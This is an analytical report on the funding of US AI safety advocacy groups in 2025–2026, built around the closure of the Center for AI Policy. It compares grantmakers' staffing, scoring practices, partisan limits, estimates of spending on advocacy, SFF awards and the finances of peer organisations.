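| Background | Entries | Advocacy weight | Advocates | Research weight | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy expert | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Close call | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Minor advocacy experience, significant research | 3 | 15% | 0.45 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Minor advocacy experience, other | 7 | 15% | 1.05 | 0% | 0 |
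| Mainly research | 15 | 0% | 0 | 100% | 15 |
| Total | 31 | | 5 | | 19 |

The ratio of 3.8 researchers to 1 advocate is approximate. Green-Lowe counted recent graduates as researchers, reasoning that academia had shaped most of their experience, and never counted time spent on AI policy research as advocacy. The close calls seem to include unfilled jobs at Longview. Researchers would still outnumber advocates by 2.2 to 1 if all five close calls were advocates, and by 8.6 to 1 if all five were researchers.

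The count also leaves out SFF's anonymous recommenders and the outsiders whom funders consult. Green-Lowe knew that funders asked for political advice, but had heard that many of the advisers were newcomers, such as first-time congressional fellows. He also thought grantmakers could too easily ignore an adviser who did not work in their office. In April 2025, just after making its refusal of CAIP final, Open Philanthropy hired someone he called an actual governance expert.

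His theory may help explain why the field generally gave more to research than to advocacy, but it is less useful for explaining what happened to CAIP in 2025. The funders presumably employed much the same kinds of people in 2024, when money was easy to raise, and Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies.

### Whether to score applications

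Green-Lowe also found that almost none of these grantmakers had awarded grants outside the effective altruism movement. He had spent five years refereeing competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 western counties. Federal law required these competitions to use a written scoring sheet. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had pledged and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results. Applicants could work out in advance whether they were likely to keep their grants.

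In Green-Lowe's view, AI safety funders lacked formal criteria for judging applications. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but weighed them "holistically". Green-Lowe could match at most three of the six to anything in its rejection email. LTFF managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average exceeded a threshold, which was 2.9 in the description he quoted. But each manager could decide what deserved a 3. One of them told Green-Lowe that he doubted "a single functional fund in the world" had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe answered with examples from mainstream foundations.

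A grantmaker objected that scoring would lead groups to chase the score. If funders counted meetings with Congress, a group could fill its calendar with hundreds of pointless ones. Under Goodhart's law, measures tend to stop working once people aim for them. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and that a restaurant has little to gain from faking a clean kitchen when cleaning it is easier. He argued that a five-page scoring sheet for a $1 million grant would rarely be worth gaming, and he would let grantmakers overrule the score if they explained why in writing.

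Advocacy is harder for a funder to check than a kitchen or a shelter. A funder cannot sit in on most meetings with congressional aides, and the aides have little reason to tell funders which visitors were useful. Green-Lowe argued that funders learn little from results in this field, because a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. When a reader objected that advocacy could be measured in more detail, he agreed and suggested counting meetings, favourable press mentions, endorsements that offices quoted in press releases, and accepted edits to bills.

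CAIP would probably have scored well on such a list, having held more than 400 meetings. But Open Philanthropy doubted whether such activity had changed much, and a scoring sheet's result on that question would have depended entirely on what was counted. One LTFF manager had wanted to compare projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and CAIP produced a 15-page estimate of its own micro-dooms in March 2024. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgement.

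Green-Lowe's case for telling applicants more is stronger than his case for points. He thought that if he had known in 2023 what funders expected for $2 million, he might have refused the job or reorganised CAIP's work to meet the target. Either would have been better for the donors, including those who were right to say no in 2025. He estimated that writing and explaining criteria would cost funders about half a percent of the money they gave away.

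### Good Ventures and the political right

The best-documented limit on what a major donor would support concerned party politics. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center", and he blamed Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. He had pieced this together from things he had heard, and he conceded that Open Philanthropy did support explicitly bipartisan work such as the Horizon fellowships.

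In his November 2024 post, Muehlhauser wrote that almost all the US policy work his organisation supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan. Because most people in AI governance leaned left, he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent, and said he regularly recommended it to "several funders". After a reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them, Muehlhauser confirmed that it had decided "some time ago" not to fund some right-of-centre advocacy. He said the exclusion had fuzzy boundaries and was much narrower than Habryka had claimed.

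Muehlhauser said this should hardly affect anyone's plans, because other donors filled the gap. His organisation advised more than 20 of them, and millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work. He said good proposals were scarce, and that after years of searching his team had found only a few good enough to recommend.

Habryka did not believe this. Muehlhauser had acknowledged that the other donors declined most of what his organisation sent them, so a group that Good Ventures would not consider faced much worse odds. Habryka also thought that the restriction discouraged people from starting such groups. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. As a check, he considered a joint fund that he believed brought in about $10 million a year from outside donors. Good Ventures gave roughly $600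 million a year, so it would take three such funds to bring the outside share up to 5%.

Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team. Habryka had calculated it across every cause Open Philanthropy worked on, including global health, and he conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance. So we can't use the figure to estimate how much conservative AI advocacy could raise. Neither man published a list of right-of-centre applicants and the outcomes of their applications. Both also had an interest in the answer, since Muehlhauser was defending his team and Open Philanthropy had cut some of its support for Habryka's organisation.

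They may also have been counting different people. Muehlhauser could be right that every right-of-centre proposal he judged strong found a donor, and Habryka could also be right that others never applied or were judged more harshly than they should have been. Open Philanthropy reported in October 2025 that Good Ventures had become willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. Its staff did not consider this a huge change because they now worked so much with other donors, but it confirms that the earlier limit had excluded some work they might have recommended.

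Nothing connects the limit to CAIP, which worked with both parties. Open Philanthropy's email to CAIP did not mention partisanship, and its staff had declined to recommend the group to any donor.

### What grantmakers have said since

In a later post, writing for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He wanted people to argue their case "loudly and repeatedly" if they expected superintelligence to kill everyone. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples included government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, companies' own safety policies and the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. None of these is a new law from Congress, so a grantmaker who judges by this record would have reason to be sceptical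 of a small group trying to pass one.

Muehlhauser also disagreed with Green-Lowe about whom funders should hire. Green-Lowe wanted them to keep recruiting until they had at least ten more people with political experience and ten from mainstream foundations. Muehlhauser wrote that senior and specialist posts needed several years of experience, but that general grantmaking jobs often suited people straight out of university. Four of his recruits had started around then, and within 18 months they had directed large sums and helped set the team's strategy. He could take on only a limited number of them before he needed more experienced managers to supervise them.

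By then Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, and it was short of grantmakers. A grantmaker who left after two and a half years on its AI governance team argued that hiring more would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find and vet the recipients. A commenter found this hard to reconcile with SFF, whose recommenders spent a month or two looking into the field and then directed millions of dollars to groups that seemed good and short of money. If that was easy, the commenter reasoned, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it was hard, SFF was doing it badly. Another possibility is that Tallinn tolerates more failed grants than Good Ventures does. If so, a lobbying group's chances depend a good deal on which of the two it can persuade.

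## Grant records and staff counts

Nobody keeps an official tally of what donors spend on AI advocacy. Two people from CAIP produced estimates in 2025, and both wanted donors to spend more. Green-Lowe counted staff and found about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance. The former research fellow used grants to estimate that advocacy receives about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of AI safety funding. Grantmakers' lists also suggest that the total is small and comes from very few institutions, but they leave out so much that the true figure could easily be half or double.

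### 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates

Green-Lowe went through the websites of organisations he knew from three years in the field, checked some people on LinkedIn, and sorted everyone by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a communications director or government relations associate as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by the work their organisation did, and counted as half anyone who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance. This gave 202.5 full-time equivalents (FTE, a unit in which two half-time workers count as one) in research and 55.75 in advocacy.

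He left out:

- government employees, and professors with no tie to a policy organisation;
- people working on technical AI safety, recruitment, fundraising or conferences;
- anyone who seemed to want AI companies left entirely to themselves;
- staff of organisations based abroad, unless their job title showed that they worked on the US;
- the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI;
- CAIP's own ten employees, who he expected would soon have to find work in other fields.

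Some of these choices matter more than others:

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's result | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With researchers spending a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |

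The last row follows Green-Lowe's own adjustment. He thought researchers who occasionally visit Congress get too little practice to be good at it. The fellow considered five to one more realistic than Green-Lowe's figure, which is about what the count gives if it includes the British groups. Researchers clearly outnumber advocates in every version. By the table's counts, CAIP's ten employees would have made up about 15% of the country's advocates, or somewhat less if its policy staff counted as researchers.

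Green-Lowe did not publish the list behind the count because some of the organisations on it present themselves as mainstream think tanks and others wanted to avoid attacks from politicians such as Ted Cruz. He offered to show it to people who emailed him under their real names with a specific question, after a video call if he didn't know them. He said he had compiled the list from public information in a few hours, so someone else could do the same. But he had made "a snap judgment" about whether each person worked on AI governance, and readers can't check those judgements without the names.

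He thought the ratio was backwards. He argued that a surveyor is worth having on a crew of a thousand builders, but on a crew of two the surveyor should pick up a hammer. Likewise, AI policy research does little good if hardly anyone takes it to Congress. His argument assumes that policy research works mainly through advocates, but officials and AI companies can also read it. The count is decent evidence of how the field divided its staff, but it doesn't show what the right division would have been.

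### Where the $20 million comes from

The fellow looked through publicly listed grants "without fully running the math" and concluded that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4)s do. The true share was probably higher, because funders don't list every grant and individual donors don't appear at all. The fellow was 90% confident it was between 1% and 15%. Another person, who knew the funding landscape, gave a best guess of 2.5% and a range of 1% to 10%.

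To turn the share into dollars, the fellow put total spending on AI safety at between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million. The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Share going to advocacy | Total of $400 million | Total of $800 million | Total of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| 2.5% | $10 million | $20 million | $50 million |
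| 15% | $60 million | $120 million | $300 million |

The largest figure is 75 times the smallest. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires the share and the total to be far off in the same direction, but $10 million and $50 million are both quite believable.

The staff count provides a rough check on spending. CAIP spent about $160,000 per employee, and at that rate 55.75 advocates would cost $8.9 million a year. Spending $20 million would have required about $359,000 per advocate. Some groups surely paid better than CAIP, and some bought advertising, but the headcount still suggests that they spent less than $20 million.

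The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gathers what is known about the field's main institutional funders, and its figures for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million. If advocacy received 2.5% of that, its share would be about $14 million. The total leaves out individual donors and some institutions, including the Future of Life Institute, and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

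Only part of this money pays for lobbying in the legal sense. *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it calls the biggest 501(c)(4) in AI safety, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. It puts the AI industry's federal lobbying at more than $100 million. That figure is not comparable with the $20 million, which would also cover work such as educational briefings and dealing with the press.

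### What SFF announced and what it awarded

In his May appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that SFF had "recently announced" it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4)s. No such limit appears in the public rules for the 2025 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) or in SFF's list of announcements. In its FAQ, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) wrote that it "doesn't target a specific type of organization". SFF may have told applicants privately or put the limit in the application form.

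Having one made practical sense because some of SFF's charitable grants go through donor-advised funds, so a 501(c)(4) would need money from another source.

Whatever the limit was, it did not shut these groups out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made awards to three of the advocacy groups that the fellow had suggested to donors:

| Group | 2025 award | Part approved early |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $285,000 |
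| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $520,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | $234,000 |
| Total | $1,808,000 | $1,039,000 |

The early money came as "speculation grants", which SFF approves before the main round finishes. The recommenders later settled on only $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which works mostly on state laws, but SFF does not reduce an early grant when the final recommendation is smaller. CAIP is not among the published awards, but SFF publishes most, not all, of its recommendations, and CAIP had closed before the results were due.

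The three awards made up about 5% of the $34.92 million that SFF expected to distribute. About 86% of the round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), so the awards were about 6% of the round's AI money. That share is at least twice the fellow's best guess for the field.

The share was probably higher a year earlier. The 2024 round distributed $19.86 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and appears to have included $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. If so, the group received about 8% of the money that year. CAIP also had an SFF grant around the same time. The Action Fund's award then fell by more than half while the round grew by three-quarters. SFF's total for 501(c)(4)s seems to have stayed about level or fallen, depending on how much CAIP and others had received.

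A limit would explain this, but SFF had also changed its recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan among the members of that year's main panel. None of them was among the four publicly named members of the 2025 main panel. SFF's method favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about, so a new panel can make a large difference. For example, a separate three-person panel whose brief was to support human freedom accounted for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 award, and the six-member main panel for only $12,000.

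The figures also depend on counting only 501(c)(4)s as advocates. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* objected that some charities, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, are advocates too. Adding their awards would raise advocacy's share of SFF's 2025 round from 5% to 13%. Adding the AI Policy Institute as well, which received $1,635,000 through a charity, would raise it to about 18%.

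### One visible grant from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's public database contains one notable grant to an AI policy 501(c)(4): $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2024. *Stop donating to AI safety research* searched 158 grants that Open Philanthropy's main AI fund made in 2025 and found three for policy work, none of them to a 501(c)(4). A commenter pointed out that the search had missed several policy grants of more than $1 million, including one to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The post's author agreed that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method, but believed that all the missing recipients were 501(c)(3)s. MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, received nearly $40 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025, about twice the fellow's estimate for all advocacy.

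Few other institutional funders appear in the records. The fellow found that the Future of Life Institute had made a fairly large grant to Encode, although it did not normally fund outside 501(c)(4)s. Longview had published no grants to such groups, the Long-Term Future Fund seemed to have made none, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, excluded them. The visible institutional money for AI policy 501(c)(4)s therefore came from Tallinn through SFF, Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded.

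### Did the money shrink or move?

AI safety funding as a whole grew quickly in 2025. Open Philanthropy's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Longview directed more than $60 million, over twice its 2024 total.

The lists suggest that advocacy got little of this growth, but they show no sign of a collapse in its funding. In the year that CAIP lost more than half its income, SFF awarded three other groups $1.8 million, more than CAIP needed for a full year. Encode had also won money from the Future of Life Institute. Some groups' funding also shifted between donors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning think tank, had recently lost Open Philanthropy's support, according to a January 2025 post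 by Benjamin Todd, and SFF awarded it $777,000 later that year.

The institutional money seems to have moved between groups. It is less clear what happened to the money from private donors, who had made many of CAIP's largest donations. CAIP's $1.6 million budget was only 8% of the estimated $20 million, and the estimate is too rough to show a change that small. Several private donors could have stopped funding advocacy altogether without a noticeable change in the totals.

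### What happens when the largest donor leaves

Funder concentration is the share of income that comes from the largest few donors. It matters because it affects how long a group can survive a refusal. Take two invented groups, each of which spends $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, raises exactly that much, and holds $300,000 in cash:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Donors (invented) | One gives $900,000, six give $50,000 each | Twelve give $100,000 each |
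| Share from the largest donor | 75% | 8% |
| Share from the largest three | 83% | 25% |
| Monthly income after the largest donor leaves | $25,000 | $91,667 |
| Monthly shortfall | $75,000 | $8,333 |
| Time until the cash runs out | 4 months | 36 months |

With no income, each group would have a three-month runway. The results in the last row differ because it divides cash by the monthly shortfall, which depends on the donors who stay. Group A has four months to replace its donor or lay people off, while Group B has three years to find another $100,000 a year. Real donors tend to give once a year rather than monthly, so either group could run short sooner.

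Group B is less secure than it looks if its donors take advice from the same people. If six of the twelve leave after hearing the same negative opinion of the group, the shortfall rises to $50,000 a month and the cash lasts six months. CAIP may have been in this position, because some of its funders relied heavily on other people's opinions.

SFF has tried to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) described SFF's matching pledges as an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". The pledges came to about $9.7 million in 2025, more than a quarter of the round, but none went to the three 501(c)(4)s in the table of awards. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the Secure AI Project was seeking individual donations of any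 size, partly to show a broader base of support.

Open Philanthropy accounted for nearly three-quarters of the roughly $550 million in funding that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists for the whole field in 2025.

### New money in 2026

The Bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
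| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, would still provide more than half the total. It reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had more than doubled the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. SFF, which has the longest public record of supporting 501(c)(4)s, would fall from about 6% of the listed money to less than 2%.

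Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and a $10 million grant to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. However, the AI grants it chose to describe in September 2026 all went to research organisations. It showed clearer interest in policy in July, when it hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of a Washington think tank, as its first managing director of public policy. The job covers US AI policy and government relations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Longview Philanthropy has also been recruiting, and the duties in its *US AI Policy Grantmaker* include getting to know advocates across the political spectrum. Both hires might make it easier for a lobbying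 group to be considered seriously, though neither organisation has promised more money for 501(c)(4)s.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but had announced $130 million by mid-2026. Its AI work focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, plans four grant rounds a year using SFF's method. Its first funding came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, so it gives applicants another chance but adds few new donors.

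AI company employees could become a larger source of funding. Coefficient Giving expects philanthropic money to grow and has been preparing for a "potential wave" of it. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had filed to go public, and that its seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Tax rules will make it hard to fund lobbying with shares that employees put into foundations or donor-advised funds, but smaller gifts from salaries don't have this problem. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of an Anthropic engineer with an income of $3 million who donates $15,000. Under the 2026 rules, none of that gift is deductible, so giving it to a 501(c)(4) costs the engineer no more than giving it to a charity.

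Anthropic itself had already given $20 million to start a bipartisan advocacy group that works on child safety, jobs and safeguards for the public. That gift equals the fellow's estimate for a year of AI safety advocacy. If all other donors together gave another $20 million, an AI company would be providing half the money.

### What the records miss

Coefficient Giving and Longview both make grants that they do not publish, and the fellow noticed that some funders say they might leave political advocacy grants off their lists. The gaps are therefore probably largest for the groups this report covers. Individual donors have no lists. Even for Tallinn, who reports his giving in unusual detail, SFF's main round is an incomplete record, because he made $51 million of grants in 2024, more than twice what the round distributed that year.

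Tax returns fill some of the gaps, but slowly. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, and can extend this to November. Groups that took the extension for 2025 therefore had until November 2026 to file, and the public may have to wait longer to see their returns. A 501(c)(4) reports its total income and spending but can withhold its donors' names. Private foundations have to list their grants, so a reader can sometimes identify a missing donor by searching foundations' returns. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund names the groups it paid but not the account holders who recommended the grants. If a group is funded by personal cheques, its donors may never become public.

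## Groups that closed, shrank or carried on

CAIP seems to have been the only Washington group lobbying on catastrophic AI risk that closed in 2025. Two comparable groups had multiplied their income in 2024. Another, PauseAI US, came within weeks of running out of cash in late 2024 but survived.

| Group | Legal form | Size | Main known donors | How it spoke of extinction | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
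| Center for AI Policy | 501(c)(4) | $1.6 million budget, ten staff | Private donors, SFF | Openly | Closed in mid-2025 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) with linked charity | $5.2 million income in 2024 | Open Philanthropy | As one risk among many | Active in June 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) with linked charity | $3.6 million income in 2024 | SFF | Mostly as a national security threat | Linked charity campaigning in 2026 |
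| AI Policy Network | 501(c)(4) with linked charity | Charity's 2026 budget: $3.87 million | SFF, through the charity | Openly, alongside rivalry between countries | Thought to have money for most of 2026 |
| Encode | 501(c)(4) | $516,000 from SFF in 2025 | Future of Life Institute, SFF | As one risk among many | Active in November 2025 |
| PauseAI US | 501(c)(3) | $300,000 budget, three staff in late 2024 | Individuals | Openly | Won a grant in May 2026 |
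| Future of Life Institute | Charity with its own 501(c)(4) | Holds a very large gift | Vitalik Buterin | Openly | Making grants in May 2026 |
| ControlAI | 501(c)(4) | – | – | Openly | Active in March 2026 |

The sizes are only a rough guide because they mix income with budgets and come from different years. The Alliance for Secure AI officially launched as CAIP was closing, too late for a fair comparison.

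The latest records include a June 2026 report to federal election regulators by ARI PAC (2026), the political action committee through which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) can support candidates. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, alongside trade unions and religious groups. A commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* believed that the AI Policy Network had money for most of 2026, but this is weaker evidence than a filing.

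### Three similar starts

ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and CAIP all started in 2023. Each raised between $500,000 and $720,000 in its first financial year, but the amounts they raised diverged in the second.

| Group | First year's income | Second year's income |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | $502,000 (2023) | $5.2 million (2024) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $719,000 (2023) | $3.6 million (2024) |
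| CAIP | $673,000 (probably to May 2024) | About $1.3 million (probably to May 2025) |

The ARI figures come from LucidoData's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd* and the Action Fund's from Siviq, two sites that republish tax filings. CAIP's first-year income comes from Impala, a nonprofit database with machine-written summaries. The $1.3 million is an estimate. CAIP spent about $2 million in total and had almost nothing left at the end, so it must have raised roughly $1.3 million after its first year.

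Impala reports that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which makes grants to political groups, gave ARI $16.8 million, but the same entry lists ARI's total income as $501,700. The two figures can't describe the same year. The income figure matches LucidoData's for 2023, so Impala's totals look more reliable than its statements about donors.

None of the three spent much at first. ARI spent about $23,000 in 2023 and the Action Fund $139,000. The Action Fund had two employees at the end of that year, according to Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*. CAIP spent about $301,500, less than half of its first year's income. Little in the three groups' first-year accounts suggested that CAIP would be the one to fail.

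ARI's growth was funded largely by Open Philanthropy, which recommended $3 million over two years for ARI (*Americans for Responsible Innovation general support*) and the same for its charity arm (*Center for Responsible Innovation general support*). According to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, that fund gave ARI $2,948,728 in 2024, or 57% of ARI's income that year. This is probably the two-year grant to ARI, recorded almost in full at the start.

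A two-year grant let ARI hire people without having to seek funding for their second year's pay. LucidoData lists ARI's 2024 spending as zero, which must be a gap in the data. ARI took in $5.2 million that year and its assets rose by about $3 million, which implies that it spent around $2.2 million. At that rate, the $3.5 million it held at the end of the year would have lasted about 19 months. The true runway was probably shorter, because ARI was growing and some of the $3.5 million may have been promised but not yet paid.

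In October 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses, apparently for the previous three months. That was more than half of what CAIP's whole organisation would later cost per quarter, which was about $400,000.

The Action Fund had also built up reserves. It took in $1.2 million more than it spent in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $1.76 million, enough for nearly nine months at that year's rate of spending. SFF then cut its award from $1,621,000 to $772,000. If all of the earlier award counted towards 2024, the Action Fund's income that year would still have exceeded its spending by about $330,000 with the smaller award, a margin CAIP did not have. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, SFF's list of groups that could use more money, still included the Action Fund and Encode.

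### How PauseAI US survived

In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) said it had money only until the end of the year. SFF had given it several early grants but, unexpectedly, nothing in the main round. With about six weeks of cash left, it was in much the same position as CAIP six months later.

PauseAI US had far lower costs. Three salaries came to $260,000 a year, events to $15,000 at most, and everything else to about $24,000, for a total of just under $300,000 a year, or about $25,000 a month. Volunteers did much of the work. The group asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025 and raised $100,000, as PauseAI US (2024) reported when it closed the appeal.

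Greg Colbourn, who lives in Britain, gave $90,000 of that as a single bitcoin. He estimated that giving through Manifund, which spared him capital gains tax, let him donate about 32% more.

The $100,000 was enough to run PauseAI US for four months, but it would have paid CAIP's costs for only a little over three weeks. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) planned a later gift of $40,000 to PauseAI US, enough to cover about seven weeks of its costs at the 2024 rate or nine days of CAIP's. A few committed individuals can fund a group of three, but CAIP would have needed dozens of them or a grantmaker.

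PauseAI US also had a fiscal sponsor, Manifund, so donors could deduct their donations while the IRS considered its application for charitable status. Manifund's own charity received the donations and passed them on, charging 5%. A donor had pledged money to CAIP's companion charity and was waiting for it to get the same kind of approval. A sponsor might have let that donor pay sooner, at least for the educational part of CAIP's work.

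As a charity, PauseAI US can do only a limited amount of lobbying. If it has opted for the numerical test, it can spend up to $60,000 of a $300,000 budget on lobbying, including no more than $15,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. Only spending counts toward these limits, so unpaid volunteers who visit their representatives use up very little of the allowance.

PauseAI US stayed small, which had drawbacks. By November 2025 it had a full-time lobbyist, but Dickens considered him less experienced than those at some other groups. Dickens also wrote that no grantmaker was supporting the organisation, which suggests that individual donors had funded it for most of 2025. In spring 2026 the group received a $200,000 grant for public awareness and community engagement, announced in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). The grant equalled two-thirds of the group's 2024 budget.

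### Other closures and near misses

The closest thing to a second closure in 2025 was the Meridian Institute, which did not lobby for AI legislation and announced in June that it was winding down. It had managed the AI Safety Fund, which held more than $10 million for safety research from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund continued after Meridian's decision, and the Frontier Model Forum later published its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

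The Foundation for American Innovation, the Republican-leaning think tank that lost Open Philanthropy's support, had a much easier transition than CAIP. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* gave it $423,500 for running costs, as a last payment to give it time to find other donors. It later got money from SFF. CAIP's private donors stopped giving without making a similar final payment. They may not have thought of themselves as leaving, since each had only made a gift.

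Other groups working on AI risk were mostly trying to grow. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has assessed applications for SFF three times, found more strong applicants in 2025 than the year before. Many were expanding faster than the fund could support, and he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that everyone seemed "eager to double their headcount". This fits the explanation several grantmakers gave CAIP, that too many good groups were competing for the same grants, better than it fits a general collapse in funding.

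Groups that organise the public continued to have money problems. PauseAI's international organisation, a separate legal entity from PauseAI US, ran the largest AI safety protest to date, with 300 people in London. It then warned in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that its cash would run out in October 2026. In November 2026, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups, both charities and 501(c)(4)s, as very underfunded. Gates thought a lack of money could make groups too timid to act when they had the chance.

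Vael Gates has a stake in the matter as the founder of one of these groups, Humans in Control, which started in January 2026. The group wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election and secure a verifiable international agreement against building AI that people cannot control. Jon Warnow took over as executive director in August. So people were still starting groups after CAIP closed, and at least one warned about losing control of AI as directly as CAIP had.

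### Speaking openly about extinction

The groups' fortunes only partly support the idea that talking openly about human extinction drove donors away. CAIP, one of the bluntest groups, closed in 2025. PauseAI US is a partial match. It tells donors that it encourages constituents to speak "plainly and directly" to their representatives about extinction, and it went without major institutional money until 2026. ControlAI is an exception. Dickens considered it the 501(c)(4) most focused on existential risk and the only one calling for a pause in AI development, yet it expanded from Britain to the United States in 2025.

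Awards by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also count against the theory that funders reject groups for mentioning extinction. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that wants governments to be able to shut down frontier AI development. Most of this was a matching pledge, so the institute had to raise money elsewhere to collect it. Two of the institute's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, sat on SFF's main panel that year. The main panel recommended only $46,000 of the award, and a separate panel concerned with human freedom recommended nearly all the rest. Still, SFF is unlikely to reject a group for mentioning extinction when it chooses people like Bourgon and Soares to assess applications.

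PauseAI US may have put grantmakers off for other reasons. It organises protests outside AI companies' offices, and some people in AI safety think these protests do harm. A commenter on Dickens's post of the previous year, *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), whose own organisation had applied to SFF, judged PauseAI "likely to be net-negative", especially its US group. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, disagreed, arguing that a group demanding a complete halt makes the requests of more cautious lobbyists look reasonable. If she is right, most of the benefit goes to those lobbyists, and a grantmaker who counts only the bills and amendments a group can claim as its own will miss it.

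The two groups with the largest known lobbying incomes, ARI and the CAIS Action Fund, use milder language. The Action Fund describes its purpose as keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting it from "AI-related national security threats". That may have helped with donors, but the two groups differed from CAIP in other ways. CAIP's former research fellow thought ARI had the largest team in the field and considerable conventional policy experience. A grantmaker could have preferred ARI for that reason, regardless of how it talked about extinction.

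It is also hard to decide which groups count as blunt. The Action Fund's linked charity, the Center for AI Safety, is to deliver lawmakers the signatures from *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 campaign by Team Human that calls for a global slowdown in AI and warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity. The two organisations evidently think the wording should suit the audience.

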